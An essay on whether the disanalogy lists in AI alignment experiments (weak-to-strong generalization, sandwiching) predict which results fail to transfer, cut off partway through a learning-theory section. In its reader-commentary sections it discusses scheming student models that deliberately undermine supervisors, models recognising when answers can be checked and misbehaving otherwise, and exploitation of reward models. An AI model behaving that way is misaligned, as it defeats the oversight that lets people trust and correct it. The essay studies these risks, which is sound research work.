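# Lists of disanalogies in AI alignment experiments, and whether they predict which results fail to transfer

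## What a disanalogy list is, and how one could be tested

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers worry most about a largely future situation in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. To get evidence before that situation arrives, they build testbeds. A testbed is an experimental setup that stands in for a situation nobody can yet study directly, called the target situation. A testbed always differs from its target situation in some ways. A disanalogy is a difference that could make a result in one fail to hold in the other, and some alignment papers list the disanalogies their authors noticed.

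The two best-known lists come from AI companies. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons why results from an Anthropic experiment, in which people answered hard questions with a chatbot's help, might not carry over to future systems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) does the same for an OpenAI experiment in which one AI model supervised another.

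A disanalogy list is both a caveat, which is how readers tend to treat it, and a set of dated predictions. For example, a group of researchers wrote down in December 2023 why their result might fail elsewhere, and later work can show whether they were right. If such predictions are good, a list helps readers decide how far to trust a result, but even a long and candid list gives false comfort if most failures have causes not on the list.

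### Why alignment research uses stand-ins

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour they rate highly. The method depends on raters who can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and nobody knows how a model trained on such unreliable judgements would behave.

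Studying that problem directly is hard for several reasons. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities, so techniques for supervising one were often unnecessary and cumbersome on the models available. Better models do not remove the difficulty. *Testbed evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI system's behaviour can look good without being good, and that in some environments nobody can observe the behaviour without running the risk in question. Also, if no one can check a system's answers, no one can tell how well a method of supervision worked. A testbed provides the known correct answers that are missing in the target situation.

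Other sciences also routinely experiment on stand-ins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes surrogate models, which researchers use in place of systems that are difficult or impossible to investigate directly. Biologists study fruit flies and mice in place of humans, and some physicists manipulate a cloud of very cold atoms to learn about black holes. Pharmacologists can eventually check a result from mice by giving the drug to people. Nobody can run the equivalent check on a black hole, which makes that case closer to alignment research, and philosophers still dispute whether an experiment on the stand-in can confirm anything about the target.

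### Two testbeds

Weak-to-strong training replaces the human supervisor with a weaker AI model. Burns and colleagues first train a small language model, the weak supervisor, on examples labeled with known correct answers. This supervisor then labels new examples, making some mistakes. Next they train a much more capable model, the strong student, on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also train the strong model on correct labels. Its score in that case, called the strong ceiling, is a rough measure of what the model can do on the task when supervision does not limit it. Weak-to-strong generalization has occurred if the student trained on flawed labels scores higher than its supervisor.

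It is not obvious that this should ever happen, because training pushes the student to reproduce whatever the supervisor wrote, including errors. But the student may already know a good deal about the task from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If so, the weak labels only have to elicit that knowledge, which means getting the model to use or report what it already knows or can do.

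The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels gets 70%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

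PGR is noisy when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a single point of student accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't show which questions the student got wrong. In the first example, the student misses 30 questions in 100. PGR is 0.5 whether all 30 are among the 40 its supervisor missed, which would suggest copying, or many of them are questions the supervisor got right. Measuring the strong ceiling requires correct labels, so nobody could calculate PGR for a task whose answers humans cannot check.

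Anthropic's later *Automated Alignment Researchers* uses the same design. It describes an attempt to have the company's model, Claude, find ways to raise PGR by itself. The weak model again stands in for humans and the strong one for models much smarter than humans, so every disanalogy in that mapping also applies to the automated search.

Sandwiching, the other testbed, keeps the human supervisor. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of a typical person and that of an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and they may not ask a clinician or open a medical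 text. The non-experts work until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then judge whether that confidence was justified. If it was not, the researchers revise the technique and start another round. The aim is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, because in the target situation no expert will be available to check the result.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their first experiment. Participants could only chat with a fixed model, not retrain it, and an answer key for multiple-choice questions replaced the experts.

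Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training differ from the target situation in different ways, so one should not expect their lists of disanalogies to match. Sandwiching uses real people, who make human errors, but someone involved in the experiment still knows better than the model does. Weak-to-strong training needs no human participants and allows as wide a gap between supervisor and student as the available models permit, but the supervisor's mistakes are those of a small model.

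### The method that Burns and colleagues recommend

In Appendix F, Burns and colleagues discuss how to study a problem that has not yet arisen. They call a setup analogous if its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future. They recommend building increasingly analogous setups and listing the remaining disanalogies each time. They also recommend listing the assumptions behind the results, and they do this for their wider plan in another appendix. One assumption is that models fresh from pretraining will not be deceptively aligned, which roughly means behaving well during training to serve other goals. Another is that the gap between supervisor and student might not exceed about four orders of magnitude of effective computing power.

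The next step is sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption or a feature of the setup and checking whether the result changes. Since nobody knows what future models will be like, a result that holds under many different sets of assumptions deserves more trust than one from a single setup, however well justified. For example, the paper suggests having human third-graders supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results are similar. It also recommends avoiding techniques that rely on assumptions likely to fail, and treats usefulness on current models as a partial check that the work is on the right track. Finally, it recommends that researchers update the setup as they learn more about how developers will build superhuman models, and revalidate earlier findings when they do.

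This is a method for improving setups and their results. Appendix F contains no procedure for the further step of scoring the list itself, which would mean going back later to see which entries mattered.

### What belongs on a list

Philosophers of science have terms for the similarities and differences between a model and the thing it represents. Mary Hesse's classic 1963 text, as summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the properties two systems share the positive analogy, the properties they do not share the negative analogy, and the properties nobody has yet sorted the neutral analogy. (John Maynard Keynes had introduced such terms in 1921, according to the encyclopedia's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).) For example, gas molecules and billiard balls both have mass, but only billiard balls have colours, a difference that is almost always irrelevant. The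 differences that matter are those that "tend causally to prevent" the target from having the property one wants to infer, in a phrase of Hesse's that the philosopher John Norton quotes in *The Material Theory of Induction*. A disanalogy list combines parts of the negative analogy that are suspected to matter causally with guesses about the neutral analogy, which can be wrong. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, and the neutral analogies proved negative only when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models*.

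A disanalogy also differs from an ordinary limitation, such as a small sample, which casts doubt on whether the result holds even in the testbed. A disanalogy casts doubt on whether a result that does hold there would carry over to the target situation. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would remain if the experiment were rerun with unlimited money and no mistakes. Bowman and colleagues used four participants' answers to 100 questions for each task. With four thousand participants and every question in the dataset, any worry about sample size would disappear. But they also revealed the correct answer after each question, which no one can do when supervising a system on open questions, and recruiting more people would not change that. Papers do not always separate the two kinds of problem. The same list includes the decision to leave out two unusually skilled participants,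 which is an ordinary limitation, so anyone who wants to score the list has to sort it first.

A scorer also has to decide whether a paper's stated assumptions count as part of its list, because an assumption about the future becomes a disanalogy if it proves false. If some pretrained models turn out to be deceptive, for example, whether Burns and colleagues foresaw that failure depends on whether their appendix of assumptions counts. Either answer is defensible, but the scorer should choose before looking at the outcomes.

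### The parts of a testable entry

An entry that later work can test has four parts: the difference, the mechanism that makes it matter, the direction in which it biases results, and the results it threatens.

Suppose a sandwiching paper contains this invented entry: "Participants had ten minutes for each question, but people who supervise AI systems at work will have about thirty seconds. Checking a model's claims takes time, so hurried supervisors will accept more false ones. Supervised answers will therefore be less accurate than in the experiment, mainly on questions where participants gained by cross-examining the model." A second team could test this by cutting the limit to thirty seconds and changing nothing else. If accuracy fell on the questions where cross-examination had helped and barely moved on the others, the entry would be right about both the effect and its cause. If accuracy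 did not fall on either kind of question, the entry would be wrong.

If the entry had read "future supervisors may behave differently from our participants", it would surely have been true, and no experiment could have counted against it.

Burns and colleagues say that future models could develop new inductive biases (tendencies to generalize in one way rather than another), but they give no mechanism and no direction, meaning whether the difference makes today's scores too high or too low. They give both for imitation saliency, the possibility that future models will copy human errors more easily than today's students copy weak models' errors. A model that represents human errors well can learn to reproduce them, and because the testbed lacks this effect, today's scores may be too high.

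Which results a disanalogy threatens depends on whether it makes the testbed easier or harder than the target situation. If it makes the testbed easier, a success there is suspect, but a failure probably carries over. The reverse holds if it makes the testbed harder. Bowman and colleagues reason this way about their fixed model. Participants who could not retrain it had fewer tools than the full design allows, so Bowman and colleagues consider success under that restriction nearly as strong as evidence from the full design. Simply counting departures from the ideal experiment would treat this restriction as a mark against the result.

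### Four outcomes, and why all of them count

A transfer failure occurs when a result found in a testbed does not hold in a setting closer to the target situation. A listed difference is a hit if later research shows that it caused such a failure, and a false alarm if researchers test it and find that it does not matter. A failure whose cause nobody listed is a miss. Listed differences that nobody has tested are counted separately as untested.

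| | Caused a failure | Tested and did not matter | Nobody tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | Hit | False alarm | Untested |
| Not on the list | Miss | No useful count | No useful count |

Some cells have no count because any experiment differs from its target in endlessly many harmless ways, such as the colour of the laboratory walls. No one can therefore work out how often the authors were right to leave a difference out, so disanalogy lists have no equivalent of the rate at which a diagnostic test comes out negative in healthy people.

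The other four counts are still informative, provided one has all of them. For example, a list might have ten entries, of which later work finds three hits and two false alarms and leaves five untested. Over the same period, researchers find six failures with unlisted causes. Three of the five tested entries were correct, or 60%, and the list covered three of the nine failures, or 33%. From the number of hits alone, a reader could learn almost nothing about whether to rely on the next list. The untested entries could also change both percentages considerably. If all five are harmless, the share of correct entries drops to 30%. If all five cause failures, it rises to 80%, and coverage rises to eight of fourteen failures, or 57%.

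Those five tested entries are probably not a random sample either. Researchers test what is easy to test and what they already suspect, so the hit rate among tested entries may be a poor guide to the rest. A false alarm is also provisional, because it shows only that the difference did not matter over the range somebody tried, in a setting that was itself still a stand-in for the real one.

Vague entries also distort the count. "Future models may generalize differently" fits nearly any failure and can never become a false alarm, so a list of such entries would have a near-perfect record. This can be fixed by asking, before looking at any outcomes, what finding would count against each entry. If no finding would, the entry should get no credit for a hit.

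### Deciding what caused a failure

Precise entries can be hard to score too, because most failures have several possible causes. A team that moves a method from a question-answering benchmark to the training of a commercial product changes the task, the model, the data and the kind of label at once. If the method stops working, an entry about any one of these will seem to explain the failure. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem within one paper. Plain training on weak labels worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer than for standard language tasks, and they listed the reason as an open question.

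Hindsight makes this worse. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton observes that the many false analogies in the history of physics look false to us only because we now understand the cases independently. An early nineteenth-century physicist who inferred that light needs a medium, as sound does, had a strong analogy by the standards of the day, and a general warning against weak analogies would not have helped. Hindsight can also make a disanalogy list look better or worse than it was. A reader who already knows why a method failed will find the cause hinted at in some loosely worded entry and record a hit. The same reader may also think a miss careless when nobody at the time had grounds to expect the failure.

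The strongest evidence for a hit comes from changing only the listed difference and seeing the result move in the direction the authors predicted. Weaker evidence is a failure in a new setting together with some measurement of the mechanism, such as one showing that the student's errors fall on the same questions as its supervisor's. A failure that an entry could explain, with nothing else connecting the two, is hardly evidence at all.

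An entry written after the relevant results are known is partly a report of them, so it deserves less credit as a forecast than an entry that another group tested years later. Burns and colleagues, for example, published several of their own sensitivity tests alongside the list, and their entry on imitation cites their finding that larger students may have more difficulty imitating the supervisor.

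The four counts leave out warnings that succeed by prompting a fix. Burns and colleagues urge researchers to fix the disanalogies on their list. If someone fixes one, later setups no longer contain it, so it causes no failures there. The entry is then still counted as untested, even if the warning was sound.

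## What the two founding papers listed

Bowman and colleagues published their list in November 2022, and Burns and colleagues published theirs in December 2023. They state whether some of the differences make their results look too good or too bad, only imply it for others, and give no indication for a few.

### The weak-to-strong result

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. For their language tests, they took 22 standard datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, and turned every question into a choice between two answers. When GPT-4 learned from the labels of a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap.

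That figure comes from plain finetuning, which trains the pretrained student further on examples of one task and penalizes it whenever it disagrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term, the confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. With this term, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap. In a summary for the public, they placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

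How much the confidence loss helps depends on the supervisor and student models. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain finetuning recovered about 25% of the gap, and adding the confidence loss raised that to nearly 80%. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning.

Burns and colleagues were cautious about these results. None of their methods worked in every setting, and plain finetuning did much worse on some chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They called the methods proofs of concept and concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Poor results from plain finetuning on a new task would therefore hardly contradict the paper. The finding that may not transfer is the more hopeful one, that training on flawed labels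 can bring out much of a stronger model's capability and that simple changes to training can bring out more.

### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues think imitation saliency may inflate today's scores, because future models will have had far more training in predicting what people think and say than today's student models have had in predicting small language models. A future model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict what the rater would say, and give human-level answers even where it could give better ones.

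As a prediction, this says that PGR will fall if someone makes the supervisor's errors easier for the student to represent while keeping the number of errors the same. If PGR stayed put, the entry would be a false alarm. (The paper's appendices contain some early tests of this kind.)

It is less clear how much of the headline result the entry calls into question. The confidence loss reduces copying, so the 80% figure might hold even if the 50% figure did not. But it also strengthens whatever the student is already confident about, so it would make matters worse if a future model were confident in the human's wrong answer. Burns and colleagues don't make separate predictions for the two methods, so a later failure of plain finetuning should not automatically count against the confidence loss.

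### Pretraining leakage

The other main entry concerns the student's pretraining data. One of the datasets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained similar questions in some form. The student may therefore have needed little training to give answers it had often seen people give. A superhuman model may have no such examples of the abilities people most want from it, because nobody has written any. It might learn those abilities indirectly, for instance through reinforcement learning, which could make them harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues say this difference could also make their results too optimistic.

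The matching prediction is that PGR will be lower for abilities the student never saw demonstrated in pretraining. A fair test requires tasks of similar difficulty, only some of which appeared in the training text, and these are hard to identify when a company does not publish its training data. The paper includes one partial check, using image models pretrained without labels.

Burns and colleagues also acknowledge a smaller case of leakage in one of their own methods. Before training the student to predict people's preferences, they trained it on the chatbot answers without the ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but people or stronger models had written some of those answers, so the student may have learned from work better than its supervisor could produce.

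Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage both arise because language models learn from human text. In the experiment, human-level answers are better than the weak supervisor's, so a student that repeats what people usually say tends to beat its supervisor. In the target situation the supervisors are people, and the same habit would bring the student down to their level. An experiment that replaced the small supervisor model with people and moved to questions that people usually get wrong would change both conditions at once, so a drop in PGR could count as a correct prediction for either entry.

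### Entries with less detail

Burns and colleagues add that weak models may make different types of errors from the ones people will make when they supervise superhuman systems. This is surely true, but human errors could be either harder or easier to overcome. Random slips would do little harm because they contain no pattern for the student model to learn, while shared misconceptions could do a great deal. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models, which would help test whether the difference matters. If the results were much the same as with small models as supervisors, this entry would be a false alarm, at least for the errors that children of that age make.

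According to a footnote, all the models in the main experiments shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. A human supervisor would share neither with the student, a more specific difference that the authors do not list. Shared training could give supervisor and student some of the same blind spots, which would make the experiment harder than the target situation in this respect, but the authors do not say this in the footnote.

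The entry on new inductive biases is too vague to earn a hit.

The entry on prompting is much better. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. For the largest models, five correct examples worked about as well as finetuning on many tasks. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompts work best on tasks the model predicts are likely to appear in text. They also suggest that prompting encourages a model to predict human writing, while finetuning encourages it to output what it knows. If they are right, both methods should do worse on tasks absent from pretraining, and prompting should decline more. This forecast is unusually good because it would be wrong if both methods declined equally. Burns and colleagues said they hoped to test it.

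Their suggestions for future work imply two further entries. One suggestion is to extend the methods to complicated generative tasks, where a model writes something instead of choosing between two answers. They call the existing setup a simplification, which suggests they expect longer outputs to be harder, but they don't say so explicitly.

The other is about optimization pressure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict human ratings, and a second model then trains to get high scores from it. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the second model may learn to exploit them. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their reward models predicted preferences on a fixed set of comparisons, and they ask whether a reward model with a high PGR would still work well when a second model is trained against it. The implied prediction is that some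 would not, so accuracy on a fixed test would overstate their usefulness.

The researchers mention one more difference only in a footnote. They checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, which nobody could do in the target situation. As a safeguard, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Methods chosen using the correct answers should look better than methods chosen without them, although the researchers don't say this.

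Whenever Burns and colleagues say which way a disanalogy might skew today's results, they warn that the results may be too optimistic. That makes sense for people worried about safety, but it means that if human supervisors turned out to get much better results than small models do, nothing on the list would have predicted it.

### The assumptions behind the plan

Appendix G.3 lists six assumptions behind a wider plan in which developers would use weak-to-strong methods to align a model that could then do alignment research. Burns and colleagues say that the list is incomplete and that the assumptions may not be valid by default.

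| Assumption | What follows if it is false | Does it affect transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models have no long-term goals and so do not deceive | The student may choose what to reveal, whatever the labels reward | Yes |
| The concepts that training elicits withstand optimization, or need to withstand only a little | A safety classifier or reward model passes its tests and then fails in use | Yes |
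| Future models have a natural concept of something like honesty, and extend it in ways people would endorse | Weak labels have nothing suitable to elicit | Yes |
| Somewhat superhuman models exist for long enough to finish the alignment work | The plan runs out of time | No |
| The first models able to automate alignment research are only moderately superhuman | The gap between supervisor and student is wider than the experiments covered | Yes |
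| Hard philosophical questions about human values can wait | The plan may fail even if its methods work | Mostly no |

Four of the six are about whether the experimental result would carry over, and it seems reasonable to score them separately from the disanalogies. The assumption about optimization repeats the worry about reward models, so it should not count as a second hit. On moderately superhuman models, the experiments already covered gaps wider than the four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) that the paper mentions, but only between models at or below roughly human level.

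### The sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used a chatbot with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. One of their two tasks used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. In the other, QuALITY, people answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes with a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the assistant to find information in it.

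Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five people for each task. The researchers dropped one person from each group who beat the assistant's best score without help, because sandwiching needs non-experts. These two people scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. The other four in each group answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 without it. They could restart the conversation whenever they suspected that the assistant was stuck on a false claim.

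| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the assistant, answers combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for human experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

In the best method without people, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked one of the attempts. Participants with the assistant beat this by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. With 100 questions, chance could easily move a score by about four points, so the gain is fairly convincing but its exact size is uncertain. The expert figures are also rough, since the one for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would score and the one for QuALITY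 comes from people with no time limit.

Participants' notes help explain the improvement. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. Some asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and checked them against the story. Someone supervising a superhuman system may have no comparable source to check against, but Bowman and colleagues don't list this as a difference.

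### Six reasons for caution

Bowman and colleagues give six reasons why chatting with a model in this way might not be good enough for supervising more capable systems. The reasons differ considerably in kind and don't all point in the same direction.

Three of the differences make the experiment easier than the target situation. The questions were unambiguous and had a small set of possible answers. Supervised answers to open questions would probably be less accurate, because people would not have four options to compare and could not tell as easily whether the question had been settled.

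Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This helped them find out which strategies worked, and it removed what the authors consider one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Without the answers, people should be worse at judging their own methods and may stop improving them too soon. The paper reports that accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. This is mild evidence against a large learning effect, although participants could have learned most of what they needed in the first dozen questions. It provides little evidence about how well people judge reliability, since nobody had to decide whether a method was ready to use.

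The third is that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the assistant had in effect received some training for this task. The authors expect supervision to matter most when people ask a model for something unlike its training. Burns and colleagues listed the same problem 13 months later as pretraining leakage. Both papers lead to a similar prediction, which in this case is that people with an assistant should gain less on unfamiliar tasks than they did here. If leakage turns out to matter, the sandwiching paper deserves credit for the earlier forecast.

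Other differences make the experiment harder. Participants could not retrain the assistant, and they could get only what it would say when asked directly. Bowman and colleagues think it likely that the model knew a good deal more, which better incentives or tools for inspecting its internal workings might bring out. This predicts that other techniques will get more correct answers from the same model. They add that eliciting hidden knowledge may become important for supervising very capable systems, which suggests a second, less optimistic possibility. As models come to know more, plain conversation could leave out more of what they know, and a method that looked adequate in 2022 would then no longer be adequate.

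The remaining two reasons are mostly about the experiment itself. Excluding the two strongest participants made it harder to notice cases where the assistant was no help, so the reported benefit may be too large for people in general. This is a weak prediction about future supervisors, because on hard enough tasks everyone will know less than the model.

The last is that participants were sometimes very confident and wrong. Access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When their combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% of the time on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that an AI system's explanations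 generally made people trust it too much.

This failure occurs inside the testbed, so it can be observed without any transfer. But the mechanism suggests a prediction that the authors don't state. If people accept false claims because they can't check them, a wider gap in knowledge should produce more confident mistakes, even if average accuracy keeps rising. This prediction is partly a reader's reconstruction, which matters if it is scored as a hit.

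### What outside readers added

Some readers mainly repeated or sharpened what the authors had already said. In the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization*, one person argued from the prompting results that leakage probably explained much of the result. The commenter reasoned that if five examples in a prompt could recover most of the gap, the student already had the knowledge and the supervisor was just eliciting it. Burns and colleagues would agree that elicitation is the aim, but they wrote only "may", while the commenter made a claim about the size of the effect, which later work can check. Hagendorff, an outside researcher quoted in AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to*, said that superhuman models would probably have abilities unknown to researchers. His claim is hard to dispute but, like the entry on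 inductive biases, too vague to score.

A more awkward objection was that the target situation may never arise. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's post of the paper by Burns and colleagues doubted that anyone would supervise a superhuman model by rating actions they could not understand. People doing so would be pressing one of two buttons more or less at random, and would presumably notice and try something else. They might train the model to follow instructions on tasks they do understand, then tell it in general terms what they want. If that works, weak-to-strong experiments make the problem look harder than it is.

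The OpenAI team was considering something similar for the long run. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that they might train a model to tell the truth on questions humans can answer and hope that this extends to questions they can't. Those labels would be mostly correct but cover only the easier questions, whereas the labels in the main experiments were often wrong but covered the same kinds of questions as the test. Burns and colleagues discuss this alternative, which they call easy-to-hard generalization, as another setup to study rather than as a disanalogy.

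The same Alignment Forum commenter asked whether the small supervisor had "the right values" but failed to understand the task. Human supervisors are supposed to know what they want, at least in broad terms. A small model that predicts preferences badly might lack the understanding, the preferences or both, and PGR doesn't show which. It isn't obvious which way that would bias the result.

Small models are also more passive supervisors than people, who can ask for a critique of an answer or break a problem into parts. Ansh, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, pointed out that a GPT-2-level model is far too weak to take part in scalable oversight, the family of methods in which supervisors get help from AI systems to judge difficult work. Ansh was explaining why researchers had studied scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization separately, but the same limitation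 means the testbed understates how well supervision could work if people combine the two.

The student also couldn't ask its supervisor questions, and other commenters on the post about the paper by Burns and colleagues thought that letting it choose informative ones would help. One of them warned that a student that gets better at learning how its supervisor generalizes will also get better at learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes, so performance could fall before it improved. This problem is close to imitation saliency, but the student's questions would be an additional cause.

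Readers also disagreed about which kind of generalization to test. Ansh distinguished generalizing from easy to difficult work within one field from generalizing between equally difficult fields. Cryptography, for instance, might be as hard as alignment research but much easier for people to evaluate. One could supervise a model well there and hope that its good behaviour carried over, and Ansh's intuition was that this would be easier. *A review of weak to strong generalization*, written by a team at the training programme AI Safety Camp in early 2024, praised the disanalogy list as useful but complained that nobody had yet demonstrated transfer between domains, or shown a strong model generalizing goals or values rather than answers. Ansh and the review both held that the existing experiments left out an important kind of generalization. If Ansh is right, adding it would make the prospects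 look better, but the review gives no reason to expect that.

A commenter on *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization* also challenged the assumption that philosophy can wait, arguing that a superhuman researcher would probably need to solve hard philosophical problems and that nobody would know how to tell whether it had succeeded. Another replied that it might not need to if people used it only for uncontroversial goals such as extending life. If the first commenter is right, the assumption does affect transfer, because philosophy becomes one of the tasks on which weak supervision has to work.

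The readers' most serious worry was deception. Ansh thought ordinary weak-to-strong experiments don't cover a scheming student, one that deliberately works against its supervisors. Ansh proposed that one team train models to undermine a method and another show that the method still works. Ansh thought this test would be too harsh on some techniques, but it was unclear how else anyone could be confident that weak-to-strong methods work on schemers.

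This was only partly new. Burns and colleagues had already stated their assumption that pretrained models are not deceptive. Bowman and colleagues had discussed in their introduction models that intentionally mislead people, but their six reasons for caution did not include the fact that their own assistant had no incentive to do so.

Neither list includes the possibility that a model could recognize the test. Ansh noted that AI systems will probably be able to distinguish the fields where people know the answers from the fields people actually care about, so a scheming model could behave well in the first and cause trouble in the second. *A review of weak to strong generalization* calls the move to questions without known answers a "leap of faith" and expects superhuman models to understand when people are taking it. This disanalogy would make experimental results look better than the results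 people get when they can't check the answers. To test for it, researchers could give a model comparable tasks, vary only the signs that somebody can check its work, and see whether it behaves worse when the signs suggest nobody can.

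## What learning theory says about the listed differences

Burns and colleagues explained informally why imitation saliency and pretraining leakage might matter. Since 2024, several groups have built mathematical models of weak-to-strong training that are simple enough to prove when a student will outperform its supervisor. Such a proof can show whether the mechanism behind a listed difference works in at least one fully specified case, and whether it makes results look better or worse. It can't show that the difference correctly predicted a failure to transfer, because that requires a result that actually failed to transfer.

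### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of choosing a category. They measure the distance between two sets of predictions as the average squared difference. The supervisor's error is its distance from the truth. The misfit is the distance between the trained student and its supervisor, in other words how much the student ends up disagreeing with the labels it learned from. Their main theorem is:

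student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount of the misfit.

The theorem requires three assumptions about the student. The set of predictors it can learn must be convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. The set must also contain the correct predictor, so the student's pretrained features must be good enough to express it. Finally, training must find the predictor in the set that is closest to the supervisor's labels over all possible data, not just a finite sample. The supervisor's errors can follow any pattern.

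The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in the same set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

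In an invented example, four coins each weigh 10 grams. The student learned in pretraining that the coins weigh the same, but not what they weigh. It can only predict a single weight for all four, and the weight that best fits any set of labels is their average. Each supervisor below is wrong by 3 grams on every coin, so each has a squared error of 9.

| Supervisor's labels (grams) | Student's prediction | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
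|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 13, 13 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 13, 13 | 11.5 | 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The supervisors are equally inaccurate, but the student removes all of the error in one case and none in another. When every label is 13, nothing the student knows conflicts with the labels, so it copies them exactly. Misfit is then zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. (In fact there can't be one, since the student and supervisor give the same answers.)

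This is the mechanism behind imitation saliency. A misconception that a future model can represent as easily as the truth would be like the row of 13s. If small models' errors are more like the other rows, today's experiments would be too optimistic.

A large misfit doesn't always help, though. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the student's loss of accuracy roughly matched its misfit. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both networks much less pretraining data, which left the larger network with worse features than the smaller one. Disagreement with the supervisor helps only if the student's features can come close to expressing the truth, and a second version of the theorem includes a penalty that grows as they get further from it. This matters for pretraining leakage because the penalty could cancel the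 gain if a model represents some superhuman ability poorly.

Charikar and colleagues also tested the relationship on three datasets of molecular properties, where gain closely followed misfit. They suggest choosing the trained student with the lowest estimated error, calculated as its supervisor's error minus its misfit. On one dataset this picked the student with the lowest true error, but the estimate was 0.90 and the true error was 1.07, so the approximations were not negligible. The rule would also be hard to use in the target situation, where nobody knows the supervisor's error.

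### Mistakes that the student can reproduce

The misfit theorem doesn't cover classification, which Burns and colleagues used for their language tests. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved a related result for classification in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that most wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same sentence, and that the student usually treats neighbours alike. To reproduce a wrong label, the student would then have to mislabel many of the neighbours too, so a student that matches the labels as closely as possible will still disagree with some of them.

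One example is a supervisor that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words, reproduce the labels perfectly and learn nothing else. A student with pretrained features that capture the meaning of sentences labels reviews more accurately than the supervisor. But it would copy the supervisor's errors if the supervisor mislabeled a whole group of similar reviews, as a person with a consistent misconception might.

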